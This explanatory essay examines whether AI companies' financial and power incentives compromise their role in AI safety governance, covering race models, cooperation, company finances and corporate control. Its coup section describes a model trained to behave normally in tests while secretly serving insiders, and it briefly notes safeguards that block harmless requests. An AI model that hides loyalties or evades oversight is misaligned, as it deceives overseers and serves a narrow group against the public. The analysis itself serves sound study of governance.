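# Whether the technology industry's financial and power incentives stop it from taking part in AI safety governance

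## What does it mean for AI companies to take part in safety governance?

AI safety governance means making, checking and enforcing rules meant to prevent serious harm from AI. Governments and AI companies both do this work. In the United States, where Congress has not agreed on a general AI law, the companies do much of it. They also profit from the systems they are supposed to keep safe, and they profit sooner if they release those systems sooner. People have long asked whether businesses in regulated industries can help govern their own products when they have this kind of conflict of interest. The question is harder to answer for AI because the companies hold much of the knowledge that a regulator would need.

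The firms at issue are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google as the four top American labs. Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that run AI models, sometimes signs the same safety commitments.

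A law needs a more precise definition than "most capable". The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state law on frontier AI, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

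### Four roles

"Taking part" covers several activities, and a company might be fit for one of them and unfit for another.

A company can govern its own conduct, usually through a safety framework, a document that lists the model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The company writes this document itself and can revise it. For example, a framework might treat the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon as dangerous, list the tests that would reveal this ability, and name the safeguards required before release.

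A company can also advise on rules that others make. Companies comment on bills, testify at hearings and publish their own proposals, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did in an essay in September 2026. Officials still make the decision, at least formally. How much a company actually influences them depends on whether they can check what it tells them.

Companies also take part by submitting to outside checks, in which the company supplies access and somebody else forms the judgement. Without the company's cooperation, an outside checker sees little more of a model than a customer does. A third-party audit is a check of a company's models or safety practices by an outside body, regardless of who chooses and pays that body. Governments run checks too. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to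 "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted the model's capabilities assessed.

Finally, someone has to decide from the test results whether a model is safe enough to release, and that is normally the company. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, but Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not say how the results would affect the decision. A company could therefore keep its promise and still release a model that did badly in the tests. Governments occasionally intervene in these decisions. Hiscott and colleagues also describe a US directive asking Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of what they could do in cyberattacks.

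Financial pressure is strongest when a company decides whether to release an AI system, because deciding against release immediately costs it revenue. Even if companies should not make that decision, it does not follow that they should not advise or give auditors access.

### Four terms

A conflict of interest exists when the party making a judgement stands to gain or lose from the outcome. A mechanic who inspects a car and is then paid to repair any faults found has one, even if the mechanic is honest and has done nothing wrong. An AI company that assesses its own model is in much the same position, except that it benefits from finding no problems.

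An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it, such as the sleep neighbours lose when a bar plays loud music until three in the morning. In September 2026, Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, accused AI developers of imposing such costs. He attributed unsafe decisions to a race among the developers and described the costs as "borne by the American people" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

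Information asymmetry in AI governance means that a company knows more about its systems than its overseers do. The company has seen failed tests, near misses and unannounced models that they may not know about, much as the seller of a used car knows about a gearbox fault that the buyer can't see.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators favor the interests of the regulated industry over the public's. Suppose a town lets its taxi owners run the board that licenses taxis, and the board repeatedly decides that the town needs no more taxis. Capture can tighten rules to keep out newcomers, as in this example, or loosen them, and AI companies are accused of both. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has repeatedly dismissed the push for regulation as capture. Olson writes that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs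 could preserve those labs' lead.

### What "stop" could mean

The claim that incentives stop companies from taking part in safety governance can mean any of four things, and people who seem to disagree about it often mean different ones.

The literal version of the claim, that companies will not take part in safety governance, is the easiest to check and the least plausible. Companies have signed one set of commitments after another, and their executives willingly appear at the signings. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed an accord at the White House and then told reporters, "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", as quoted by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. His statement is open to doubt, but it suggests an industry that is willing to take part.

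A more serious version is that companies agree to safety measures but competition keeps them from following through. A company may sincerely want to delay a model but expect a rival to release a similar one anyway, in which case the delay would lose customers without protecting anyone. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* attributes the problem to a lack of uniform, enforceable standards, which invites a "race to the bottom" in which some firms cut corners for profit and the rest of society bears the consequences.

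Others suspect that companies take part only to weaken the rules. On this view, participation itself does harm, because a voluntary commitment (a public promise that no law obliges the company to keep) may reassure politicians enough that they never pass a law. Ee and O'Brien raised this possibility about the 2023 promises, which they thought might either help bring about regulation or block it.

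The last version is about whether AI companies should take part. A judge who owns shares in a company should step aside when that company comes to court, and perhaps AI companies should step aside in the same way. A company's record of good behaviour does not refute this claim, since the judge has to step aside however honest she is. But exclusion can be partial, since one can bar a company from deciding whether to release a model and still want its engineers to give evidence.

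Companies should participate more in safety governance if the problem is competition, because they need ways to bind one another, but less if the problem is bad faith.

### The case on each side

The strongest argument against the companies applies even if their leaders are sincere. Deciding whether a model is safe enough takes judgment. Someone has to choose which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model, what score is alarming and whether a fix has worked, and people can honestly disagree about each choice. People whose employer gains if the model is judged safe will tend to settle their doubts in that direction, even without lying. Those who would suffer from a mistake take no part in these decisions, and outsiders cannot easily correct this bias because the company holds the evidence.

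This reasoning applies even to calls for restraint. Olson reports that the investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere in proposing new regulation in his September essay, and also that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". If even these proposals can be seen as serving the company's interests, then sincerity is not enough, and somebody without a stake should make the decision.

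The opposing case starts with the fact that a regulator must specify something to measure. A threshold of 10^26 operations is fairly easy to apply, but it measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do. The rule therefore misses a company that gets the same capability from less computing, and it covers a large model that is harmless. California's legislators saw this problem and acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks. They ordered a yearly review of the definitions, with input from industry and others. The people who train the models are best placed to suggest a better measure. Their experience also matters for safeguards, because it is hard to write a good rule about monitoring AI systems without having watched a system slip past its monitors.

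The speed of AI development makes it harder for outsiders to govern. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September 2026 that technological advances had helped to make an earlier set of congressional AI principles obsolete. President Trump said outsiders would struggle to get into the models, partly because they are complex. Some writers go further and conclude that industry should govern itself. A contributor to City Journal sees self-regulation as the best prospect for sensible measures, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the September accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard.

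Developers' knowledge is a reason for rule-makers to hear from them, but it does not show that developers should decide the rules. Companies' interest in the outcome is a reason not to let them decide, though it leaves open whether they should give evidence. Developers can have both useful knowledge and a conflict of interest, and California's legislators accepted something close to this view. They wanted to "leverage industry expertise", but also found that voluntary reporting by developers was too uneven to protect the public. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, likewise complain that leaders have swung between industry-led self-regulation and strict approval before release, and argue for rules that give civil society and affected people a voice.

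Whether AI companies' knowledge justifies giving them a say in regulatory decisions depends on whether a regulator can get that knowledge without doing so. A company that expects a bad test result to delay its product has a reason to test less or to describe the result favorably. If that effect is large, even a regulator with full authority may decide on poor information. If it is small, or if inspection and penalties can overcome it, companies' knowledge justifies only a duty to inform the regulator.

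### Commitments and laws since 2023

- July 2023: Seven companies agree to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI safety according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
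- September 2026: Six companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report.
- December 2026: The six accept their first deadlines, including one to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### What would count as evidence

A company's signature on a safety agreement is weak evidence either way of whether it is taking part in governance, because signing requires little of it. Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies had already taken, in some form, or promised some of the steps in the 2026 accord. How a company acts when safety requires it to give something up is better evidence.

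If competition prevents companies from keeping their word, we would expect them to loosen their safety frameworks when rivals catch up, or shorten their tests to meet a launch date. There is some evidence of loosening. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. But a company may also drop a protocol because it turned out to be useless. The timing of the change helps distinguish these cases, as do the company's reasons, which SB 53 now requires large developers to publish within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks.

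A company would provide evidence on the other side if it held back a profitable model, kept holding it back while rivals released theirs, and let outsiders see why. OpenAI may have done the first of these on September 28, 2026, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. A day later, Duball notes, *The New York Times* reported that the company had ignored staff warnings about cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack. News about one company gave both sides possible evidence within two days, which is a good reason to look for patterns across companies and years.

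Companies in the same market also appear to differ in their safety conduct, which suggests that incentives do not completely determine it. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) covers a safety ranking in which Anthropic came first. The same ranking found that the industry as a whole was failing to address existential threats, so incentives may leave companies some room to behave better, but not enough.

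The charge that AI companies take part in safety governance only to weaken the rules can't be tested if opposing a law counts as weakening it and supporting a law counts as capture, because then no conduct could count against the charge. A better test is to ask who would pay for a given rule. A company that backs an enforceable rule that would cost it more than its rivals is hard to accuse of capture, but a company is hard to defend if it praises regulation in public while lobbying in private to remove the penalties.

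The case for excluding companies from safety governance is stronger if the outside bodies that would replace them have the skill, access and independence to judge a frontier model. Their independence is currently in doubt. Anthropic has suggested METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, as a possible third-party evaluator, but sceptics in the industry object to the financial and personal ties between the two. Olson adds that many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of AI models for their analysis. Excluding everyone with such ties would also exclude much of the available expertise.

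## How do profit and competition pull against safety?

Safety work usually delays the release of a new model, and an AI company earns nothing from the model until customers can use it. The work is also expensive. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say its costs include testing, research into a system's effects on society, and the profit lost when a careful company decides not to build a product. They doubt that higher sales or fewer lawsuits will always cover these costs. All three gave OpenAI as their affiliation, so the account comes from inside the industry.

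A company that delays can also lose its place in the market. The first company to offer a new kind of system can win customers who later find it hard to leave, and it can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals. Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage may be weak or absent, since a latecomer can copy the leader's research and knows more about what customers want.

The AI market of 2026 gives some support to both views. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the amount of data its models process, with a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who pay by use can switch quickly to a better model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly reflects a period when its models compared poorly with its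 rivals'. Over the same months, OpenAI regained momentum with new models and steep price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Falling behind therefore costs a company sales, but customers who can leave easily can also return, so a company that holds a model back for safety may lose a few months of sales rather than its position for good.

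### Bills that fall due during a delay

A delay hurts a company more when its costs continue in the meantime. A restaurant that closes for a week to fix a gas leak still owes rent, and the higher the rent, the more its owner will want to reopen. AI companies have committed to enormous payments like this, mainly for data centres and computing power.

Anthropic disclosed its own commitments in an updated securities filing on 2 November 2026, shortly before it listed on the stock market. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that they came to about $895.4 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure. Revenue for the three months to 30 September was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, but quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion,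 and an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million, which Anthropic blamed mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, so the net figure is a poor guide to how the business is doing.

About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four more quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion in revenue. Anthropic's revenue therefore has to keep growing to cover the computing power it has already ordered, as well as salaries.

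The pressure is less immediate than the total commitments suggest. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and the listing brought in another $81 billion. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments carry conditions or termination rights that apply before the arrangements take effect, and that Anthropic expects $447.5 billion, about half of the total, to fall due by the end of 2030. Anthropic could hold back a model for several months without running out of money. A long pause, or a series of pauses, would be harder to afford, because the payments due by 2030 average about $105 billion a year.

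OpenAI has less financial room because it remains far from profitable. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It lost $1.09 for each dollar it took in, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts revenue for the whole of 2025 at $13 billion and the loss at $21 billion.

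A company with losses on this scale depends on investors to survive, and it may abandon earlier commitments to raise revenue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising in ChatGPT "unsettling" and a "last resort", but the company introduced it in February 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). This reversal concerned the business rather than safety, but ChatGPT's users could see it, whereas almost nobody outside the company would know if it shortened a safety test.

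### What investors expect

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the range it had expected (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). After the first day of trading, on 19 November, the market valued the company at $1.75 trillion (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors pay this much only because they expect revenue to grow for years, so news of a delay can lower the share price even when the company is doing well. Managers have reason to care about the price even if they never sell their own shares, because the company uses shares to pay staff and may need to sell more to raise money.

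Anthropic has some protection against this pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders also keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so shareholders who object to a delay cannot simply replace the people who ordered it.

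Shareholders can still sell, however, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value the stock less because of the company's public duties. Anthropic itself warned buyers that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. A prospectus usually lists every risk its lawyers can identify, so the warning is weak evidence that safety measures hurt the business much. It does make it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't told. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, tells investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has been a public company for only a few weeks, so investors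 have no record to test yet.

### Who pays for an accident

Pressure from revenue, fixed costs and investors would do little damage if a company also paid for all the harm its models caused. It would then wait whenever the risk of an accident outweighed the cost of waiting. But most of the people a serious AI accident would hurt are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders.

Securities law reflects this division. It obliges a company to tell investors what they might lose, and nobody else has a comparable right. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. This complaint is really about the law, since Anthropic was filling in a form designed for investors. Anthropic did warn in the filing that its technology could pose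 "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

A catastrophe of that size would hurt shareholders too, but each company would bear a small part of the loss and keep most of the profit it made by moving quickly.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how large the gap between a company's interest and the public's can be. Suppose a firm has a model ready for release. Waiting three months for more safety work would cost the firm $2 billion in lost competitive position, but would cut the chance of a $500 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The expected harm to society would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, a benefit two and a half times the cost of waiting.

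However, the firm could be made to pay only $50 billion, because that is all it has. Spending $2 billion would cut its expected bill for an accident by only $0.5 billion, from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, so it ships.

The managers could accept every number a regulator would use, care about the public to some degree, and still ship. Waiting would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, but $4.5 billion of that would benefit other people. For waiting to look worthwhile, the managers would have to value each dollar of benefit to others at least a third as much as a dollar of the firm's own money. If the firm were rich enough to pay for more of the damage, it would choose to wait once its possible bill passed $200 billion.

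In practice, nobody knows whether waiting will cut a risk from 2% to 1%. If it cut the risk by only 0.4 percentage points, the benefit to society would be $2 billion and the delay would barely be worth its cost. No existing test can distinguish a 0.4-point reduction from a full-point one, so the firm's own staff have to judge how much waiting would reduce the risk.

### Adding a rival

The next example, also with invented numbers, adds a second firm in the same position. If one firm ships while the other waits, the firm that ships takes $2 billion of business from the other. If both ship or both wait, no business moves. Waiting still saves each firm $0.5 billion in expected damages. The table shows the results relative to both firms shipping.

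| | Rival waits | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | Each gains $0.5bn | Firm loses $1.5bn, rival gains $2bn |
| **Firm ships** | Firm gains $2bn, rival loses $1.5bn | Neither gains or loses |

If the rival waits, the firm makes $2 billion by shipping and $0.5 billion by waiting. If the rival ships, the firm breaks even by shipping and loses $1.5 billion by waiting. Shipping is better for the firm in both cases. The rival reasons the same way, so both ship, although each would be $0.5 billion better off if both had waited.

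Shipping is worth $1.5 billion more than waiting in either case, so an expected penalty above $1.5 billion would make waiting the better choice. If a regulator catches only one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $15 billion to have that effect.

In this version, the lost position is no longer a loss to society, because whatever one firm loses the other gains. If both firms delay, neither is worse off, which helps to explain why some AI executives who would not slow down alone called in September 2026 for everyone to slow down together. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as showing that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but treats pacing as something the whole industry has to do. In his reading, Anthropic is also telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to automate AI research, so the company thinks its survival depends on the work that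 many people most want to slow down.

### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models safety as a matter of degree, rather than as the yes-or-no choice in the two-firm example. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from a fixed range and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of a disaster, which ruins every team.

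Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each chooses a safety level equal to the range of capabilities divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, a range of 1 and an enmity of 1, the level is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the level falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the two teams instead had an enmity of one half, they would choose full safety. A wider range of capabilities also raises safety, because capability then usually decides the race and teams gain less by taking risks.

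More surprisingly, disaster can be more likely when every team can see every other team's capability. The leader then knows that the team behind it could win by skimping on safety, so it keeps its own safety low enough that overtaking would not be worth the risk. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, which is almost nothing in a close race. For the same two teams as before, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds, compared with one half when they knew nothing. A team that cannot tell where it stands has less reason to cut corners, because it does not know whether doing so would change who wins.

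AI companies are nearer to the second case than the first. They can test one another's models on the day of release, and the leaders are close together. They also have strong views about who should win. Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", as EconoTimes quotes him. In the model, a company that builds AI because it fears what others would do with it has high enmity, which makes it less careful, however good its intentions.

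However, the model assumes one race with one finish line and one winner, whereas real companies release AI models every few weeks and share the market. Askell and colleagues think AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead without ever reaching an end. They find that the pressure to hurry remains as long as the leaders are close, but a company in such a race can see what its rivals did last time and respond. The finding about information also covers only how capable each team is. In the model, no team can check how careful its rivals are being, which a company would want to know before it agreed to wait.

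### When rivals can afford to be careful

Askell and colleagues ask when two companies in this position would both choose to be careful. They call this cooperation, and they mean only that each company keeps up an acceptable level of safety work. The companies can go on competing over everything else. A company should cooperate if it expects to do better that way, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate too. Five things make this more likely:

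- The company trusts its rival to cooperate.
- Both gain a lot if both cooperate.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that defects alone gains little.
- Both lose a lot if both defect.

In the invented example above, shipping is worth $1.5 billion more to a firm than waiting, whatever its rival does. The firm would ship even if it were certain that its rival would wait, so trust can't help until the payoffs change.

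Suppose wary customers avoid a firm that ships alone, costing it $1.7 billion of the $2 billion it would otherwise have gained. Shipping alone is now worth $0.3 billion, less than the $0.5 billion from waiting together. The firm would therefore prefer to wait if its rival waits. But if the rival ships, waiting would leave the firm $1.5 billion worse off than shipping too, so it needs to be about 88% sure that the rival will wait. If a firm that waited alone lost only $1 billion instead of $2 billion, perhaps because its customers were on long contracts, it would need to be only about 71% sure.

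Repeated competition also helps, because companies can reward a rival's restraint and retaliate if it cheats. Askell and colleagues therefore think that a single-round example makes matters look worse than they are. Very fast progress would reduce this benefit, because a company that expects one decisive lead has little to fear from later retaliation. 吕's article also reports that Anthropic has told investors it may soon reach a point where AI helps produce two years of progress in one, measured by the pace of 2018 to 2024.

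The paper also acknowledges that real agreements are vague, so a company may not be able to tell whether its rival has kept its word, and may itself underinvest in safety without deciding to.

### The commercial case for safety

Safety can also be good for business. Economists who study product safety generally find that markets reward it if customers can tell which products are safe. Companies buy a growing share of AI services, and a bank will not keep paying for an AI agent that deletes its records. Amodei has argued that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety, and Anthropic, which built its reputation on safety, took in more money than OpenAI in the third quarter. This shows that safety and commercial success are compatible, but not that safety won the customers, since Landymore credits Anthropic's lead among businesses to its coding tools.

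Customers also dislike safeguards that get in their way. In September 2026 Anthropic promised that its new models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, while OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fewer interventions may mean better-aimed safeguards. But customers notice when a safeguard blocks a harmless request, and they never learn about other people's dangerous requests that it stopped. Askell and colleagues add that buyers cannot inspect a complex model, just as passengers cannot inspect the software that flies their plane.

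Insurers could in principle inspect AI companies for safety. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents will charge a careless company more, or refuse to cover it until it improves. This works for accidents that an insurer can afford. Anthropic warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports. If no insurer offers that cover, premiums can't push companies to prevent such an incident.

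Liability law has the same limit, since a court cannot collect more than a company owns. Victims must also show which company harmed them. People who have lost trust in what they read online because AI systems have filled it with fakes would struggle to prove that. The threat of a lawsuit is more serious when the victim and the cause are both clear, as in the case over the hack of Hugging Face.

Staff have a different kind of influence because skilled researchers are scarce, often care about safety, and know things that customers and courts do not. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", the message set off a discussion across the industry, Huamani reports. The resignation did not stop anything on its own. Employees who stay often own shares in the company. OpenAI's stock-based pay came to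 $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). An employee with a large holding may worry about a release and still become much richer if it goes ahead.

Finally, companies fear that a disaster at any one of them would bring harsh rules down on them all. This is probably the commercial motive best suited to preventing catastrophes, because the whole industry would suffer even if the courts could recover very little. But a careful firm would suffer the backlash along with the firm that caused the accident, so each has a strong reason to want its rivals to be careful and a weaker reason to be careful itself. The fear therefore gives firms more reason to support common rules than to hold back alone.

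These motives work best against harms that happen often, fall on paying customers, have an obvious cause and cost less than the company is worth. For example, a company hardly needs a regulator to make it fix an agent that leaks a client's files or invents figures in the client's accounts. The motives work badly when a model helps someone make a biological weapon, because the user got what he asked for and the victims were never customers. Investigators might not be able to establish which model he used, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Companies and their customers also cannot learn from experience if the first accident is irreversible.

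Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies have not cut safety to get there first is that regulation, liability and the market have together made them pay for more of the harm they cause.

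## What power do AI companies gain, and what holds it in check?

A fine deters a company that wants money, but it has less effect on a founder who would give up money to control the technology. In the two-firm example above, an expected penalty of $2 billion would be enough to make a firm wait, but a founder who would give up $20 billion to decide how the most powerful AI is used would release the model anyway.

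People can want this kind of control for decent reasons. They may fear what a rival or a hostile government would do with the technology, or trust their own judgement more than other people's. A small shareholding is therefore no evidence that somebody doesn't want power. Altman was running OpenAI when he told the US Senate in May 2023 that he held no equity in it. Amodei owned about 2% of Anthropic in August 2026, when the company was preparing shares with extra votes for him and the other founders, according to Dina's *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (2026).

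### Where the power comes from

Training a frontier model requires enormous computing capacity, and whoever has reserved the chips, buildings and electricity can make everyone else wait. Anthropic's October 2026 filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). No university and few governments could compete at that scale.

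A company also controls its strongest models before it releases them. Its staff can use them for research before outsiders know what the models can do, and the company largely chooses who gets access next. Restricting a powerful model, as OpenAI did with the first preview of GPT-5.6, can guard against misuse, but it can also concentrate power because it gives an advantage to the people who still have access.

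Governments that build AI into their work come to depend on its supplier. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department and other agencies that relied on the models could not replace them immediately, so they got six months to switch. The government could still punish Anthropic for refusing. But Anthropic was using its power to limit what the government could do to citizens, so weakening AI companies does not always make the public safer.

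Money is a more familiar source of power. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, argue that the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies is the greatest risk AI poses to society. They put US spending on data centres at about $750 billion in 2026, and think the companies want to capture the much larger value that whole industries, from software to legal services, now create. Their best example of what the money can do comes from Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, where local officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, the township had to settle, and the project went ahead.

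Any rich property developer might have done the same, so the case shows the power of money more than the power of AI. Schneier and Sanders also concede that demand for huge data centres may fall as Chinese labs make strong models cheaper to run and people run them on their own devices. The leading companies would then lose some of their power. Schneier and Sanders dismiss the companies' rival political campaigns over AI safety as mostly marketing, and would rather discuss corporate power than superintelligence. But a danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit, and one of the most serious arguments about concentrated power concerns catastrophe.

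### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the ministries. A coup can fail if enough of them refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, troops refused to storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. AI that outperformed the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could do much of the work of soldiers and civil servants, and it might not refuse.

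Davidson and colleagues describe several ways someone could use AI to stage a coup. A head of government or chief executive could build an AI workforce that obeys only them. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to behave normally in tests but secretly serve them, and the hidden loyalty would spread to every army or ministry that adopted the model. Or a few people could keep certain AI capabilities to themselves. In their online summary, *AI-enabled coups*, they consider leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup, and think one could happen even in an established democracy.

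The argument depends on AI replacing people who can use force, which would require armed forces to give AI much more than administrative work. It also depends on one group having a large lead. The leading companies in 2026 are close together, so exclusive access to a new model may give a company a lead of only a few months. However, outsiders can compare only the models they have access to, and a company that used AI to speed up its own research might pull ahead before anyone else noticed.

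Nobody has tried such a coup, so the argument is a forecast. But somebody could check some of the relevant facts now, such as who inside a company can secretly use its strongest model or alter its training. Davidson and colleagues want companies to train models to refuse to help with coups, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several independent groups to share access to the strongest capabilities. They do not treat the state as a safe alternative to the companies, since a president who took over the leading lab would have the same opportunity as its chief executive. Olson quotes the investor Gavin Baker on the broader worry: "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence."

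### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI's founders shared some of this worry. They set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they thought that was the most trustworthy structure for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) recounts that Google's for-profit lab led the field at the time. Altman said in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Critics later quoted this against the company in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

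Computing power soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, and Microsoft became its main backer. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary and could dismiss the chief executive. The board's directors had a duty to the mission rather than to investors.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, to Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and to any staff who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Many staff were loyal to Altman and also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about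 $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The board had complete authority on paper, but it could not use it while staff were able to take their knowledge to Microsoft. It might have done better if it had explained itself. It is also unclear whether the dispute was about safety. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If Toner is right, the distinction between trust and safety matters less, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

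In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Former employees and others signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to prevent this. They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, and that any wish to build AGI had to come second. They quoted Brockman's statement that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped the plan.

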